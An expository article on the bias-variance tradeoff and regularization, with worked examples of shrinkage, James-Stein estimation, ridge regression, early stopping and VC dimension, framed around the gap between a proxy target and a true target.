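# The bias–variance tradeoff, regularization and the restraint of proxy optimization

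## Bias, variance and the other ways an estimate can be wrong

In statistics and machine learning, the bias–variance tradeoff is a tension between two kinds of error in estimating a quantity from limited data. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many repeated samples and the true value. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. An analyst can usually reduce the variance by pulling the estimate toward something that does not depend on the data, such as an earlier guess or a simpler formula, but this adds bias. Regularization means doing this deliberately, in the hope that the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

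The idea of a bias–variance tradeoff comes from statistics. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces it back at least to 1952, when the statistician Ulf Grenander wrote of an "uncertainty principle", and also finds it in a 1990 textbook. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) brought it to machine learning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, which also gave the equation that splits squared error into its parts.

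A bathroom scale can illustrate the equation. Suppose a 70 kg person has a scale that reads 0.5 kg heavy and also jitters, so its readings scatter around 70.5 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The person steps on it a few times and averages the readings. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, a page from a statistics textbook, describes a scale with the same two faults: it reads 3 pounds heavy, and it sticks in a different spot at each weighing. A 130-pound person gets readings of 132, 134 and 131.5, which average 132.5. More weighings would bring the average closer to 133, not to the person's true weight of 130.

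Metrologists, who study measurement, make the same distinction. In the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), random error is a measurement's difference from the average that infinitely many repeat measurements would give. Systematic error is the part of the error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when the measurement is repeated. In the scale example, a reading's random error is its difference from 70.5 kg, and the remaining half kilogram is systematic error.

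### Fitting a sample is already the optimization of a proxy

Taking the average of a set of readings solves an optimization problem, because the average is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from the readings. Most supervised machine learning solves the same kind of problem on a larger scale. A loss function scores a single prediction, for instance by its squared distance from the right answer. The *risk* of a prediction rule is its expected loss over the whole population of cases, and the *empirical risk* is its average loss over the cases in the sample.

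The goal is to minimize the risk, but nobody can compute it because nobody knows the distribution from which the cases come. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe this as trying to minimize "a quantity that we cannot actually evaluate". The standard solution is empirical risk minimization, which replaces the risk with the empirical risk and minimizes that. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* states this as a general principle. The training error, which Neal calls a "surrogate" for the true risk, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the learner optimizes in place of the risk.

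Empirical risk can be a misleading proxy when a model fits noise. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of a physicist who plots the force needed to drag objects of various weights over a rough surface. The points lie almost on a straight line. A sufficiently wiggly curve passes through every point and has zero empirical risk, while the line leaves small errors. The physicist still prefers the line, believing that the remaining scatter is measurement error. If so, the curve overfits by reproducing that error, and it predicts the force for new objects less accurately than the line does.

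The empirical risk of a guess *a* for the scale is the mean of (*a* − reading)² over the weighings so far. The risk is the expected value of (*a* − reading)² for a future weighing, which is (*a* − 70.5)² + 1. The risk is lowest when *a* is 70.5, and neither formula contains the number 70.

This example involves three different numbers. The **true target** is the quantity the owner cares about, 70 kg. The **proxy target** is the value the proxy would settle on with unlimited data, 70.5 kg. The **estimate** is the value from this morning's few readings, perhaps 71.1 kg.

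### Splitting the squared error

Write *â* for the estimate, *m* for its average over repeated samples, and *t* for a target. Then

*â* − *t* = (*â* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*).

Square both sides and average over samples. The cross term is 2(*m* − *t*) times the average of (*â* − *m*), and that average is zero because *m* is by definition the average of *â*. What remains is

E[(*â* − *t*)²] = (*m* − *t*)² + E[(*â* − *m*)²],

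or squared bias plus variance.

A third term appears when the analyst scores the estimate against a fresh observation *y* instead of against the target. Let *y* = *t* + noise, where the noise averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent of the sample. The same expansion gives

E[(*y* − *â*)²] = σ² + (*m* − *t*)² + E[(*â* − *m*)²].

No estimator can remove the σ² term, called irreducible noise, because it comes from the new observation. If the owner averages four readings, the average has a variance of 0.25, and the expected squared error in predicting the scale's next reading is 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25. When predictions depend on an input *x*, the equation holds at each *x* separately, with *t* as the mean of *y* for that input.

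This simple form depends on squared error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, review the Bregman divergences, a wider family of losses for which a similar split holds. That split does not hold for a count of misclassified cases.

Neal rightly insists that bias and variance don't have to trade off mathematically, since a sum of two terms can fall because both terms fall. The case for a tradeoff rests on how particular methods behave. Geman and colleagues consider two extreme ways of fitting a curve to noisy points. A curve that runs through every point has no bias at those points, but it inherits all of their noise. A curve that the analyst picks before seeing any data has no variance but is probably badly wrong. Smoothing lies between the two. It averages neighboring points, which reduces the noise but also blurs any genuine peaks and valleys.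 This is the basis for their much-quoted claim that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". The behavior of very large neural networks has since cast doubt on that claim.

Where the tradeoff holds, an unbiased method can be the wrong choice. *The total survey error framework*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, presents a thought experiment of running one survey 1,000 times and looking at the spread of the answers. In practice the researcher gets only one run, and a procedure whose answers cluster tightly, slightly to one side of the truth, can land closer on a typical run than one whose answers center on the truth but scatter widely.

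### Biased against what?

The derivation left *t* open, and the bias of an estimate depends on what *t* stands for. Geman and colleagues specify the quantity when they describe a fit as "biased as an estimator of" the mean of *y* given *x*. The average of the scale's readings is unbiased as an estimator of 70.5 kg, but the same average has a bias of 0.5 kg as an estimator of 70 kg. Many writers on machine learning don't discuss this choice because they assume that the labels in the data are exactly what one wants to predict.

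Sometimes they aren't. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a 1995 project in which Rich Caruana and colleagues built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The labels recorded which patients had died. A neural network predicted those deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86 (a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a rule-learning program trained on the same records learned that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

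The rule was correct about the records. Doctors knew that asthmatic patients were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. But the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care. The rule got this backwards, and a hospital that followed it would have given asthmatics lower priority. There is no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths. Tal argues that errors of this kind persist "independently of data limitations", and a model trained on any number of perfect labels would have learned the same rule about asthma.

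Ordinary testing does not catch the problem either. Machine learning practitioners usually hold back part of the data and check predictions against it. For the scale, that means checking the average against further readings from the same scale, which are also half a kilogram too heavy. The expected error of 1.25 computed above does not include this fault. Finding it takes outside information, such as a second scale or, in the pneumonia case, a conversation with physicians. The JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for a known systematic error, so the remaining problem is errors that nobody has noticed.

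### Three parts of the gap

With two targets in play, the distance from an estimate to the truth has three parts. Write *P* for the proxy target and *T* for the true target:

*â* − *T* = (*â* − *m*) + (*m* − *P*) + (*P* − *T*).

The first part is **sampling noise**, and more data reduces it if the method pools the data. If one reading has a variance of 1, the average of four has a variance of 0.25, and the average of a hundred has a variance of 0.01. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a classifier that doesn't pool its data and instead copies the label of the single nearest example. In their example, the right answer is the same everywhere, but one label in ten is wrong. The best possible rule errs 10% of the time. This classifier errs about 18% of the time however many examples it has, because each prediction depends on one noisy label.

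The second part is **regularization bias**, which the analyst chooses. It comes from restraint, which is any device that stops the fit short of the proxy's optimum, such as a penalty, an early stop, or a smaller class of models. The bias remains if the analyst holds the restraint constant, but it can go to zero if the analyst relaxes the restraint as data accumulate. Geman and colleagues describe this as the general recipe for methods that become exact in the limit, which "slowly remove bias", slowly enough that the variance vanishes too.

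The last part is **target error**, here 0.5 kg. Taking more readings from the same scale doesn't change it, and neither does fitting them differently. With a hundred readings and no restraint, the expected squared error against the true weight is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, nearly all of it from target error.

Regularization bias and target error are both fixed offsets, and they combine before anything is squared:

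E[(*â* − *T*)²] = variance + (regularization bias + target error)².

Their signs therefore matter. Suppose the owner takes a single reading and moves it a fifth of the way toward a default, perhaps a weight from an earlier checkup. The resulting estimate is 0.8 times as far from the default as the reading was (0.8 is the shrinkage factor, *c*), and the variance drops from 1 to 0.64. The table compares a default of 68 kg with one of 73 kg.

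| Estimate from one reading | Average estimate (kg) | Variance | Expected squared error against 70.5 (proxy target) | Expected squared error against 70 (true target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reading as it stands | 70.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Moved a fifth of the way toward 68 | 70.0 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Moved a fifth of the way toward 73 | 71.0 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.64 |

Measured against the proxy target, the two defaults do equally well, and both beat the raw reading by accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance. Measured against the true weight, one default exactly cancels the scale's bias, while the other doubles the total bias and leaves the owner worse off than with no restraint. No number of readings from this scale can show which has happened.

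Offsets cancel less neatly when a model makes predictions for many inputs. They still add at each input, but the overall bias is the average of the squared sum, which depends on whether the offsets tend to match or oppose each other across inputs. Brown and Ali discuss linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, where they do neither. One offset comes from using a straight-line formula when the truth is curved, and the other comes from the penalty. The error left by the best linear fit is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, including the distortion from the penalty, so the average squares add and neither offset can cancel the other. In their experiment with regression trees, by contrast, measured bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, although even the best tree of that size still missed the target. This happened because the average of many trees is not itself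 a tree of the same size, and it fitted better than any single one could. Nobody had chosen that part of the bias, so "chosen by the analyst" describes the simple cases best. A target error may also be correlated with the other offsets, and a scale that reads heavy for everyone puts the same offset into every prediction.

The classical theory of regularization concerns the first two parts and assumes that the proxy target is the right one. People also restrain optimization when they worry about the third part, target error. A school may limit how much it drills pupils for an exam, and an AI developer may limit how far training raises the score from a reward model, a model trained on people's judgments of outputs. Some writers see one phenomenon behind both overfitting and Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Is restraining the optimization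 of a proxy the same tradeoff as the one between bias and variance, and how does restraint affect target error?

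## Proofs for shrinkage and early stopping

In this section, "error" means the expected squared distance between an estimate and the proxy target. The simplest proof that a biased estimate can have lower error than an unbiased one requires estimating only a single mean.

### Shrinking one mean

Take one reading *x* with mean θ and variance *s*², and measure everything from the default, so that the default is zero. An estimate that moves part of the way toward the default is then *c* times *x*, where *c* is the shrinkage factor. Its average is *c*θ, which misses θ by (1 − *c*)θ, and its variance is *c*²*s*². The error is

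(1 − *c*)²θ² + *c*²*s*².

At *c* = 1 this is *s*², the error of the raw reading. If we lower *c* by a small amount ε, the squared bias rises from zero to ε²θ², while the variance falls by about 2ε*s*². When ε is small, ε² is much smaller than ε, so for any θ, a small enough move toward the default reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

To find the best factor, set the derivative with respect to *c* to zero. That gives −2(1 − *c*)θ² + 2*cs*² = 0, or

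*c** = θ² / (θ² + *s*²),

and the error at this point is *c** times *s*². The best factor is close to 1 when the mean lies many standard deviations from the default, and close to 0 when the default is almost right.

For the bathroom scale with a default of 68 kg, θ is 2.5 and *s*² is 1. The best factor is about 0.86, which leaves an error of 0.86. The factor doesn't need to be exact here, since the 0.8 in the earlier table left an error of 0.89, and any factor between 0.72 and 1 beats the raw reading. With a default of 60 kg, θ is 10.5 and the best factor is 0.99. A factor of 0.8 then gives an error of 5.05, about five times that of the raw reading.

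The formula for *c** contains θ, the number the owner stepped on the scale to find. A fixed factor below 1 helps only if θ is not too large, because the squared bias grows without limit as θ does. If the reading replaces θ in the formula, the resulting rule still helps at some values of θ and hurts at others, because the square of a reading averages θ² + *s*² rather than θ², and a single squared reading is very noisy. With one or two means, every rule that beats the raw readings at some values of the means does worse than them at others.

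### Three or more means

With three means the situation changes, as Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*. Suppose there are *k* independent readings *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ, each normally distributed with variance 1 around its own mean θᵢ. The quantity to keep small is the total squared error over all *k* means. The raw readings have a total error of *k*, one unit for each. In 1961 James and Stein published a simple rule with a smaller total error for every possible set of means, provided that *k* is at least 3. Measure each reading from a default fixed in advance, let *S* be the sum of the squared readings, and estimate each mean by

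(1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*) *X*ᵢ.

The one-mean formula explains where this comes from. If all *k* readings share one factor *c*, the total error is (1 − *c*)²Σθᵢ² + *c*²*k*, and the best factor is 1 − *k*/(Σθᵢ² + *k*). The sum Σθᵢ² + *k* is unknown, but *S* has exactly that average. A single squared reading was too noisy to use as an estimate in the one-mean case, but a sum of several is steadier. Together, the readings give information about how far the means tend to lie from the defaults, even if the means are unrelated. Using *k* − 2 instead of *k* corrects for the fact that the average of 1/*S* is larger than one over the average of *S*.

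This leaves a gap in the argument, because the factor now depends on the same noisy readings that it multiplies. Integration by parts closes it. For a normal reading with variance 1, the average of (*X*ᵢ − θᵢ) times a smooth function of the readings equals the average of that function's derivative with respect to *X*ᵢ. Expand the squared error of the James–Stein estimate and apply this identity to the cross term, where the function is *X*ᵢ/*S*. The derivatives add up to (*k* − 2)/*S*, and the total error comes out as

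*k* − (*k* − 2)² E[1/*S*].

The second term is positive whatever the means are, so the total is below *k*. With two means, *k* − 2 is zero, so the rule makes no adjustment.

How much the rule reduces the total error depends on the defaults. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper bound on the total error of *k* − (*k* − 2)²/(*k* − 2 + Σθᵢ²). With 18 means and perfect defaults, the total error is 2 instead of 18. If Σθᵢ², the sum of the squared distances from the defaults, is 16, the bound is 10. With very bad defaults, *S* is huge, the factor is almost 1, and the estimate hardly differs from the raw readings. A fixed factor would still pull the readings toward the bad defaults. *S* sometimes falls below *k* − 2, which makes the factor negative. Replacing negative factors with zero lowers the total error further.

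### Eighteen baseball players

Statisticians were slow to adopt the method. Efron and Morris report that John Tukey told a 1972 meeting that it would save no more than ten percent in practical situations. They responded with an example that used batting averages, which are a player's hits divided by official attempts, or at-bats. They took the averages of 18 major-league players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and tried to predict each player's average for the rest of the season.

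They first converted the averages to a scale on which each has a variance of about 1. They then pulled every player toward the group mean, which changes *k* − 2 in the formula to *k* − 3 because the group mean is estimated from the same data. The shrinkage factor was 0.209, so each estimate kept only about a fifth of the player's distance from the group mean. On the converted scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, close to the 18 that theory predicts. The shrunken estimates had a total 3.5 times smaller, 5.01, and were closer than the raw averages to the later averages for 15 of the 18 players.

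One season of 18 players is a small test, and Efron and Morris say they contrived the problem to illustrate the method. But they deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter whom they expected to be a hard case, and they say they considered no examples besides the ones they published.

The theorem covers the total error, so shrinkage can still make the estimate of a single mean worse. Clemente began the season at .400, the rule pulled this down to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the year. The raw average was off by .054 and the shrunken one by .056. Thurman Munson began at .178 and went on to hit .316, so pulling his average up to .244 reduced the error from .138 to .072. Efron and Morris note that the expected error for one mean can be as much as about *k*/4 times its error without shrinkage, with a maximum of 4.6 times in the baseball problem. The worst case arises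 when one mean is far from the default and the others are close to it, because the others keep *S* small and the pull strong.

A team deciding whether to sign one player therefore can't rely on the theorem. If it has reason to think the player is unusual, it should be wary of the group mean. Efron and Morris offer a compromise that limits how far any estimate may move from its raw value. With a limit of about 0.68 standard deviations, the maximum for one mean falls from 4.6 to 1.52, and the method keeps 80% of the expected improvement. Clemente's estimate becomes .351, very near his later average. In these data, though, the limit made the largest single error worse, because Munson's estimate needed the full shrinkage toward the group mean.

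All 18 players had the same number of at-bats, so Efron and Morris could use one shrinkage factor for all of them. They also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, where the noise differed between cities. Each city got its own factor, and the noisier estimates moved further toward the default. One city had a rate 29% above expectation with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and another had a rate 21% above expectation with a standard deviation of 4 points. The method moved the first estimate to 3.5% above expectation and the second to 19%, which reversed their order.

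### Ridge regression, one direction at a time

Linear regression usually has this unevenness. Suppose a chemist predicts the yield of a reaction from temperature and pressure, and the two have mostly risen and fallen together in past runs. The data then contain plenty of information about the effect of raising both but very little about the effect of raising one while lowering the other. Rotating the inputs makes this exact by replacing them with uncorrelated combinations, or directions, which here are roughly their sum and difference. For each direction, let *d*² be the sum of its squared values over the sample. If the noise in the outcome has variance σ², the ordinary least-squares estimate of the coefficient in that direction has variance σ²/*d*².

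When the data vary little along a direction, *d*² is small and the least-squares coefficient for that direction varies widely from sample to sample. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) addressed this problem in *Ridge Regression*, where they complained that least-squares coefficients often made no sense in terms of the physics or chemistry of the process. The coefficients also tend to be too large. On average, the squared length of the fitted coefficient vector exceeds that of the true one by the sum of σ²/*d*² over all directions.

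The Gauss–Markov theorem shows that least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased linear estimator. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that ridge regression can still improve on least squares because ridge estimates are biased, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Consider a single direction in which the least-squares coefficient is *â*. Moving the coefficient from *â* to some other value *a* raises the sum of squared residuals by *d*²(*a* − *â*)². Ridge therefore minimizes *d*²(*a* − *â*)² + λ*a*², and the solution is

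*a* = [*d*² / (*d*² + λ)] *â*.

This is shrinkage toward zero with a separate factor in each direction. Where the data vary a lot, *d*² is large compared with λ and the factor is close to 1. Where they vary little, the factor is close to 0. If the true coefficient is α, the error in that direction is

[λ/(*d*² + λ)]²α² + σ²*d*²/(*d*² + λ)²,

which is the one-mean formula again, with σ²/*d*² as the variance of the reading.

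In an example with two directions, *d*² is 10 and 0.1, both true coefficients are 1 and the noise variance is 1. Least squares has errors of 0.1 and 10, a total of 10.1, nearly all from the weak direction. With λ = 1, the shrinkage factors are 0.91 and 0.09. The error in the strong direction barely changes, from 0.1 to 0.09. In the weak direction, the variance drops from 10 to 0.08 and the squared bias rises from 0 to 0.83, which gives an error of 0.91 and a total of 1.0 across both directions.

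Ridge gets most of this gain by shrinking the weak coefficient, which the sample could not estimate precisely, almost to zero. The penalized estimate of 0.09 contains almost no information about the true value of 1, and setting the coefficient to zero would have given a total error of 1.1.

Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive λ always gives a lower mean squared error than least squares. This is because, as with a single mean, the variance falls as soon as λ rises from zero, while the squared bias barely increases at first. Any positive λ below σ² divided by the largest squared coefficient gives an improvement. For a single direction with coefficient α, the best λ is exactly σ²/α², which is 1 for both directions in the example.

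As before, the best amount of restraint depends on the coefficients being estimated. If the true weak coefficient is 5 instead of 1, least squares still has a total error of 10.1, because its error doesn't depend on the coefficients, but the total for ridge with λ = 1 rises to about 20.8. Ridge with λ = 0.04 would have done better than least squares, with a total of about 7.2. Hoerl and Kennard conceded that nobody can choose a λ that is sure to help without some upper limit on the size of the coefficients, but replied that in practice coefficients are never infinite and analysts usually know something about plausible values. They proposed plotting the coefficients against λ and using judgment, and did not think that a fully automatic choice was possible.

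### The penalty as a prior belief

That reply has a precise form. Suppose that before seeing the data the analyst believes each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². Bayes' rule combines this belief with the least-squares estimate by weighting each according to its precision, which is one over its variance. The estimate has precision *d*²/σ² and the prior has precision 1/τ². The average of the resulting distribution is *â* multiplied by

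(*d*²/σ²) / (*d*²/σ² + 1/τ²) = *d*² / (*d*² + σ²/τ²).

This is the ridge factor with λ = σ²/τ², so a large penalty corresponds to a confident belief that the coefficients are small. In the example, λ = 1 means a prior standard deviation of 1. That prior suits coefficients of 1 but is badly wrong for a coefficient of 5, which lies five standard deviations from zero. Hoerl and Kennard point out that readers who dislike treating coefficients as random can instead regard ridge as least squares with a cap on the length of the coefficient vector, which makes the penalty one way of restricting the class of models.

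The James–Stein rule fits the same description, except that it estimates the spread of the means from the readings. Efron and Morris derive it this way, supposing that the means come from a normal distribution of unknown spread. With many means, the rule does nearly as well as if the spread were known in advance. It also works when the means don't come from a normal distribution, because its guarantee holds for every set of means.

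### Early stopping

An analyst can get a similar effect with no penalty at all, by fitting the model gradually and quitting early. Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With a step size of η, each step moves the coefficient in a given direction by η*d*²(*â* − *a*), or a fraction η*d*² of its remaining distance to the least-squares value. The remaining distance is therefore multiplied by 1 − η*d*² at every step. After *t* steps the coefficient is

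*a* = [1 − (1 − η*d*²)*ᵗ*] *â*.

This is again a shrinkage factor for each direction. Such a method is called a spectral filter because the factor depends only on the spectrum, the set of *d*² values. With a step size of 0.05, the remaining distance in the strong direction above halves at every step, so only a millionth of the initial distance is left after 20 steps. In the weak direction, each step removes only half a percent of the remaining distance, so the coefficient has covered about 10% of the initial distance after 20 steps and needs almost 140 to get halfway. Gradient descent first fits what the data determine well and takes much longer to fit the part that is mostly noise, so stopping early mainly leaves out the noisy part.

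The algebra is simpler in the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow. If *t* now denotes the number of steps times the step size, the factor becomes 1 − exp(−*td*²). At *t* = 1 the factors are almost exactly 1 and 0.095, and the total error is 1.01, compared with 1.00 for ridge with λ = 1. The table compares ridge with gradient flow at matching settings, where *t* = 1/λ.

| Method | Factor, strong direction | Factor, weak direction | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
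|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.10 | 10.10 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.60 | 2.85 |
| Gradient flow, *t* = 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 4.10 | 4.23 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Gradient flow, *t* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 1.01 |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.23 | 0.03 | 1.26 |
| Gradient flow, *t* = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 1.12 | 0.04 | 1.16 |

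The errors of both methods follow the same U-shaped curve, with too much bias at one end and too much variance at the other. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, at matching settings, the error of gradient flow is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge, for any inputs, true coefficients and stopping time. The result requires only that the average outcome is a linear function of the inputs and that the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance for every case.

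Let *u* = *td*². In each direction, the bias is proportional to exp(−*u*) for gradient flow and to 1/(1 + *u*) for ridge, and the first is never larger than the second. The variance depends on the square of the shrinkage factor, which is 1 − exp(−*u*) for gradient flow and *u*/(1 + *u*) for ridge. The gradient flow factor is at most 1.2985 times the ridge factor, so its variance is at most 1.6862 times the ridge variance. Since this bound holds in each direction, it also holds for the sum over directions. The largest ratio in the table is 1.49, at λ = 0.1 and *t* = 10.

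The gap is smaller when each method uses its best setting. Ali and colleagues show that if the coefficients are random and no direction is favored, early stopping at the best time has an average error between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression with the best penalty. In a simulation with 500 cases and 1,000 inputs, the ratio was 1.0036.

Early stopping is exactly equivalent to a penalty whose weight varies by direction. Gradient flow stopped at time *t* gives the same coefficients as a quadratic penalty with weight *d*²/(exp(*td*²) − 1) in each direction. In the example at *t* = 1, that weight is about 0.95 in the weak direction and 0.0005 in the strong one. An experiment in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) worked backward from the coefficients of a linear regression after 500 steps of gradient descent to estimate the penalty that would account for them.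 Solving the regression again with that penalty and no early stopping reproduced the coefficients.

### Which of the two is better

Early stopping barely shrinks the coefficients in the strong directions, so it works best when the true coefficients are large there and small elsewhere. Suppose the strong coefficient is 10 and the weak one is 0. A ridge penalty large enough to suppress the noise in the weak direction also noticeably shrinks the strong coefficient. The total error is about 0.59 with the best λ and about 0.13 with the best stopping time.

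Ali and colleagues had proved their bound for predictions on new cases only on average over random coefficients, and wrote that they didn't know whether it held in general. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that it does, though with a constant that may be larger than 1.69. The proof assumes that the relationship really is linear, that the inputs have a fairly regular distribution, and that the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. They also found families of problems in which ridge, even with the best λ, is worse than early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size.

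Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, studied the opposite case, where random coefficients are spread evenly over all directions. Except in trivial cases, early stopping at the best time is then worse than ridge with the best penalty. They also ran gradient descent on the penalized problem and found that with the best λ the error falls at every step instead of following a U-shape, so there is no reason to stop early. Their result fails if the coefficients line up with the strongest direction, where early stopping has the advantage. The choice of method, like the choice of λ, therefore depends on facts about the coefficients that the analyst doesn't have. But a 22% loss from wrongly choosing early stopping in the even case is small compared with what ridge can lose in the uneven one.

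*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) extends the benefit beyond squared error to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If the relationship has the assumed form, early-stopped gradient descent approaches the best possible predictions as the sample grows, even with more parameters than cases. However, the theorem uses an "oracle-chosen" stopping time, which is picked with knowledge of the true distribution.

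### When to stop

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derive a rule for choosing the stopping time from the sample size. They compare two runs of gradient descent that start from the same point, one using the sample and the other a hypothetical run using the whole population. The population run moves toward the true function, and its remaining distance from that function is the bias. The sample run drifts away from the population run toward a function that fits the noise, and the gap between the two runs is the variance. The time to stop is when the variance begins to grow faster than the bias shrinks.

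They study a flexible family of curves rather than a fixed list of inputs. A number *r* describes how strongly the true function concentrates in the directions that gradient descent learns first, with larger values meaning an easier function. For a sample of *m* cases and a constant step size, the rule is to stop after *m* to the power 1/(2*r* + 2) steps. The bound on the distance from the true function then shrinks in proportion to *m* to the power −*r*/(2*r* + 2). If *r* is 1, increasing the sample from 10,000 cases to 160,000 raises the number of steps from 10 to 20 and halves the bound.

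Yao and colleagues call these rates suboptimal, since other results suggest that the best power for *r* = 1 is −1/3 rather than −1/4. They also find that beyond a certain value of *r*, ridge stops benefiting from an easier function, while early stopping continues to improve. This advantage matches the example with coefficients of 10 and 0. The rule is incomplete as practical advice because it depends on *r*, which the analyst doesn't know, just as the owner of the scale doesn't know θ.

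### Choosing the restraint with held-out data

The usual way around this is to set aside part of the data. Suppose a clinic weighs many people twice and measures all weights from some common default. Write *x* for a person's first reading and *y* for the second. Both have mean θ and variance *s*², with independent noise. The expected squared error in predicting the second reading from *c* times the first is

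E[(*y* − *cx*)²] = *s*² + (1 − *c*)²θ² + *c*²*s*².

The last two terms are the error of the shrunken estimate, and the first does not depend on *c*. So the factor that best predicts the second readings also brings the estimates closest to θ, and the clinic can find it without knowing anyone's θ. The sum of (*y* − *cx*)² over all the people is smallest when *c* equals the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*². Because the two noises are independent, *xy* averages θ², while *x*² averages θ² + *s*². With enough people, this ratio converges to the best common factor.

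The first readings alone would not have been enough for this, because a factor of 1 "predicts" them from themselves with zero error. Similarly, the training error in regression falls whenever λ falls or *t* rises, so an analyst who used training error to choose the amount of restraint would always choose none.

For ridge regression, the analyst fits the model on one part of the sample for a range of λ values, measures each fit's average squared error on the other part, and keeps the λ with the lowest error. Early stopping takes less computation to tune, because one run of gradient descent passes through every value of *t*. The analyst checks the held-out error periodically during the run and keeps the coefficients from the point where it was lowest. When data are scarce, the analyst can use cross-validation, which divides the sample into several parts, holds out each in turn and averages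 the errors.

A held-out set is a finite sample, so the chosen setting will differ somewhat from the best one, and its held-out error will slightly understate its true error because the analyst picked the lowest of many noisy estimates. This usually does little harm when the analyst is choosing a single setting such as λ or *t*. As with the scale, held-out data cannot reveal a target error.

Some methods don't need held-out data. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) devised a stopping rule that uses only the training data and proved bounds on the resulting error. Stark and Steinberger estimate the noise variance and the overall size of the coefficients from the sample, then put both into the formula for the best penalty. The James–Stein rule is similar, with *S* as the estimate of size.

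### Why the best restraint weakens as data accumulate

If the owner of the scale averages *n* readings instead of taking one, the variance falls from *s*² to *s*²/*n*, and the best factor becomes θ²/(θ² + *s*²/*n*). With the default of 68 kg, it is 0.86 for one reading and 0.998 for a hundred. A factor of 0.8 reduces the error with one reading, but with a hundred it makes the total error about 0.26, roughly 26 times the plain average's 0.01, because averaging leaves the squared bias at 0.25.

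In ridge regression the weakening is partly automatic. Each *d*² is a sum over cases, so with a hundred times as much data of the same kind, the values in the example rise from 10 and 0.1 to 1,000 and 10. The best λ is still 1, but the factor in the weak direction rises from 0.09 to 0.91. Total error is now 0.101 for least squares and 0.092 for ridge, so ridge's improvement has shrunk from tenfold to about 9%. Many writers divide the sum of squares by the number of cases before adding the penalty. λ itself then has to fall as the number of cases grows, and Stark and Steinberger's best value is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of cases. The stopping time of Yao and colleagues follows the same pattern, since it grows with the sample.

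In all of these cases, as the variance goes to zero, the best factor goes to 1, and both the best restrained estimate and the unrestrained one converge to the proxy target.

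## Structural risk minimization and the evidence from very large models

Ridge regression and early stopping restrain the fit within one class of models. An analyst can also restrain the fit by choosing a smaller class, such as straight lines instead of wiggly curves. In a 1974 book on pattern recognition, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis gave a general method for choosing the class, called structural risk minimization. Before seeing any data, the analyst lists classes in order of capacity, which is roughly the variety of patterns a class can fit. The analyst then finds the model with the lowest training error in each class, adds to that error a term that grows with the capacity of the class and shrinks as the sample grows, and keeps the model with the lowest sum. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues applied the idea to handwritten digits in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*,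 where they controlled capacity through the inputs and the learning algorithm as well as the form of the classifier.

### Measuring capacity

The theory is simplest for rules that answer yes or no. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points yes or no, some rule in the class reproduces the labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

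Rules that answer yes above some cutoff on a line have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can label the lower of two points yes and the higher one no. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can produce all eight labelings of three points that don't lie on one line, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. The dimension is close to the number of adjustable parameters in these cases, but it can be much larger. Rules that answer yes wherever sin(θ*x*) is positive have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because a wave of the right frequency can match any labeling of any number of suitably placed points.

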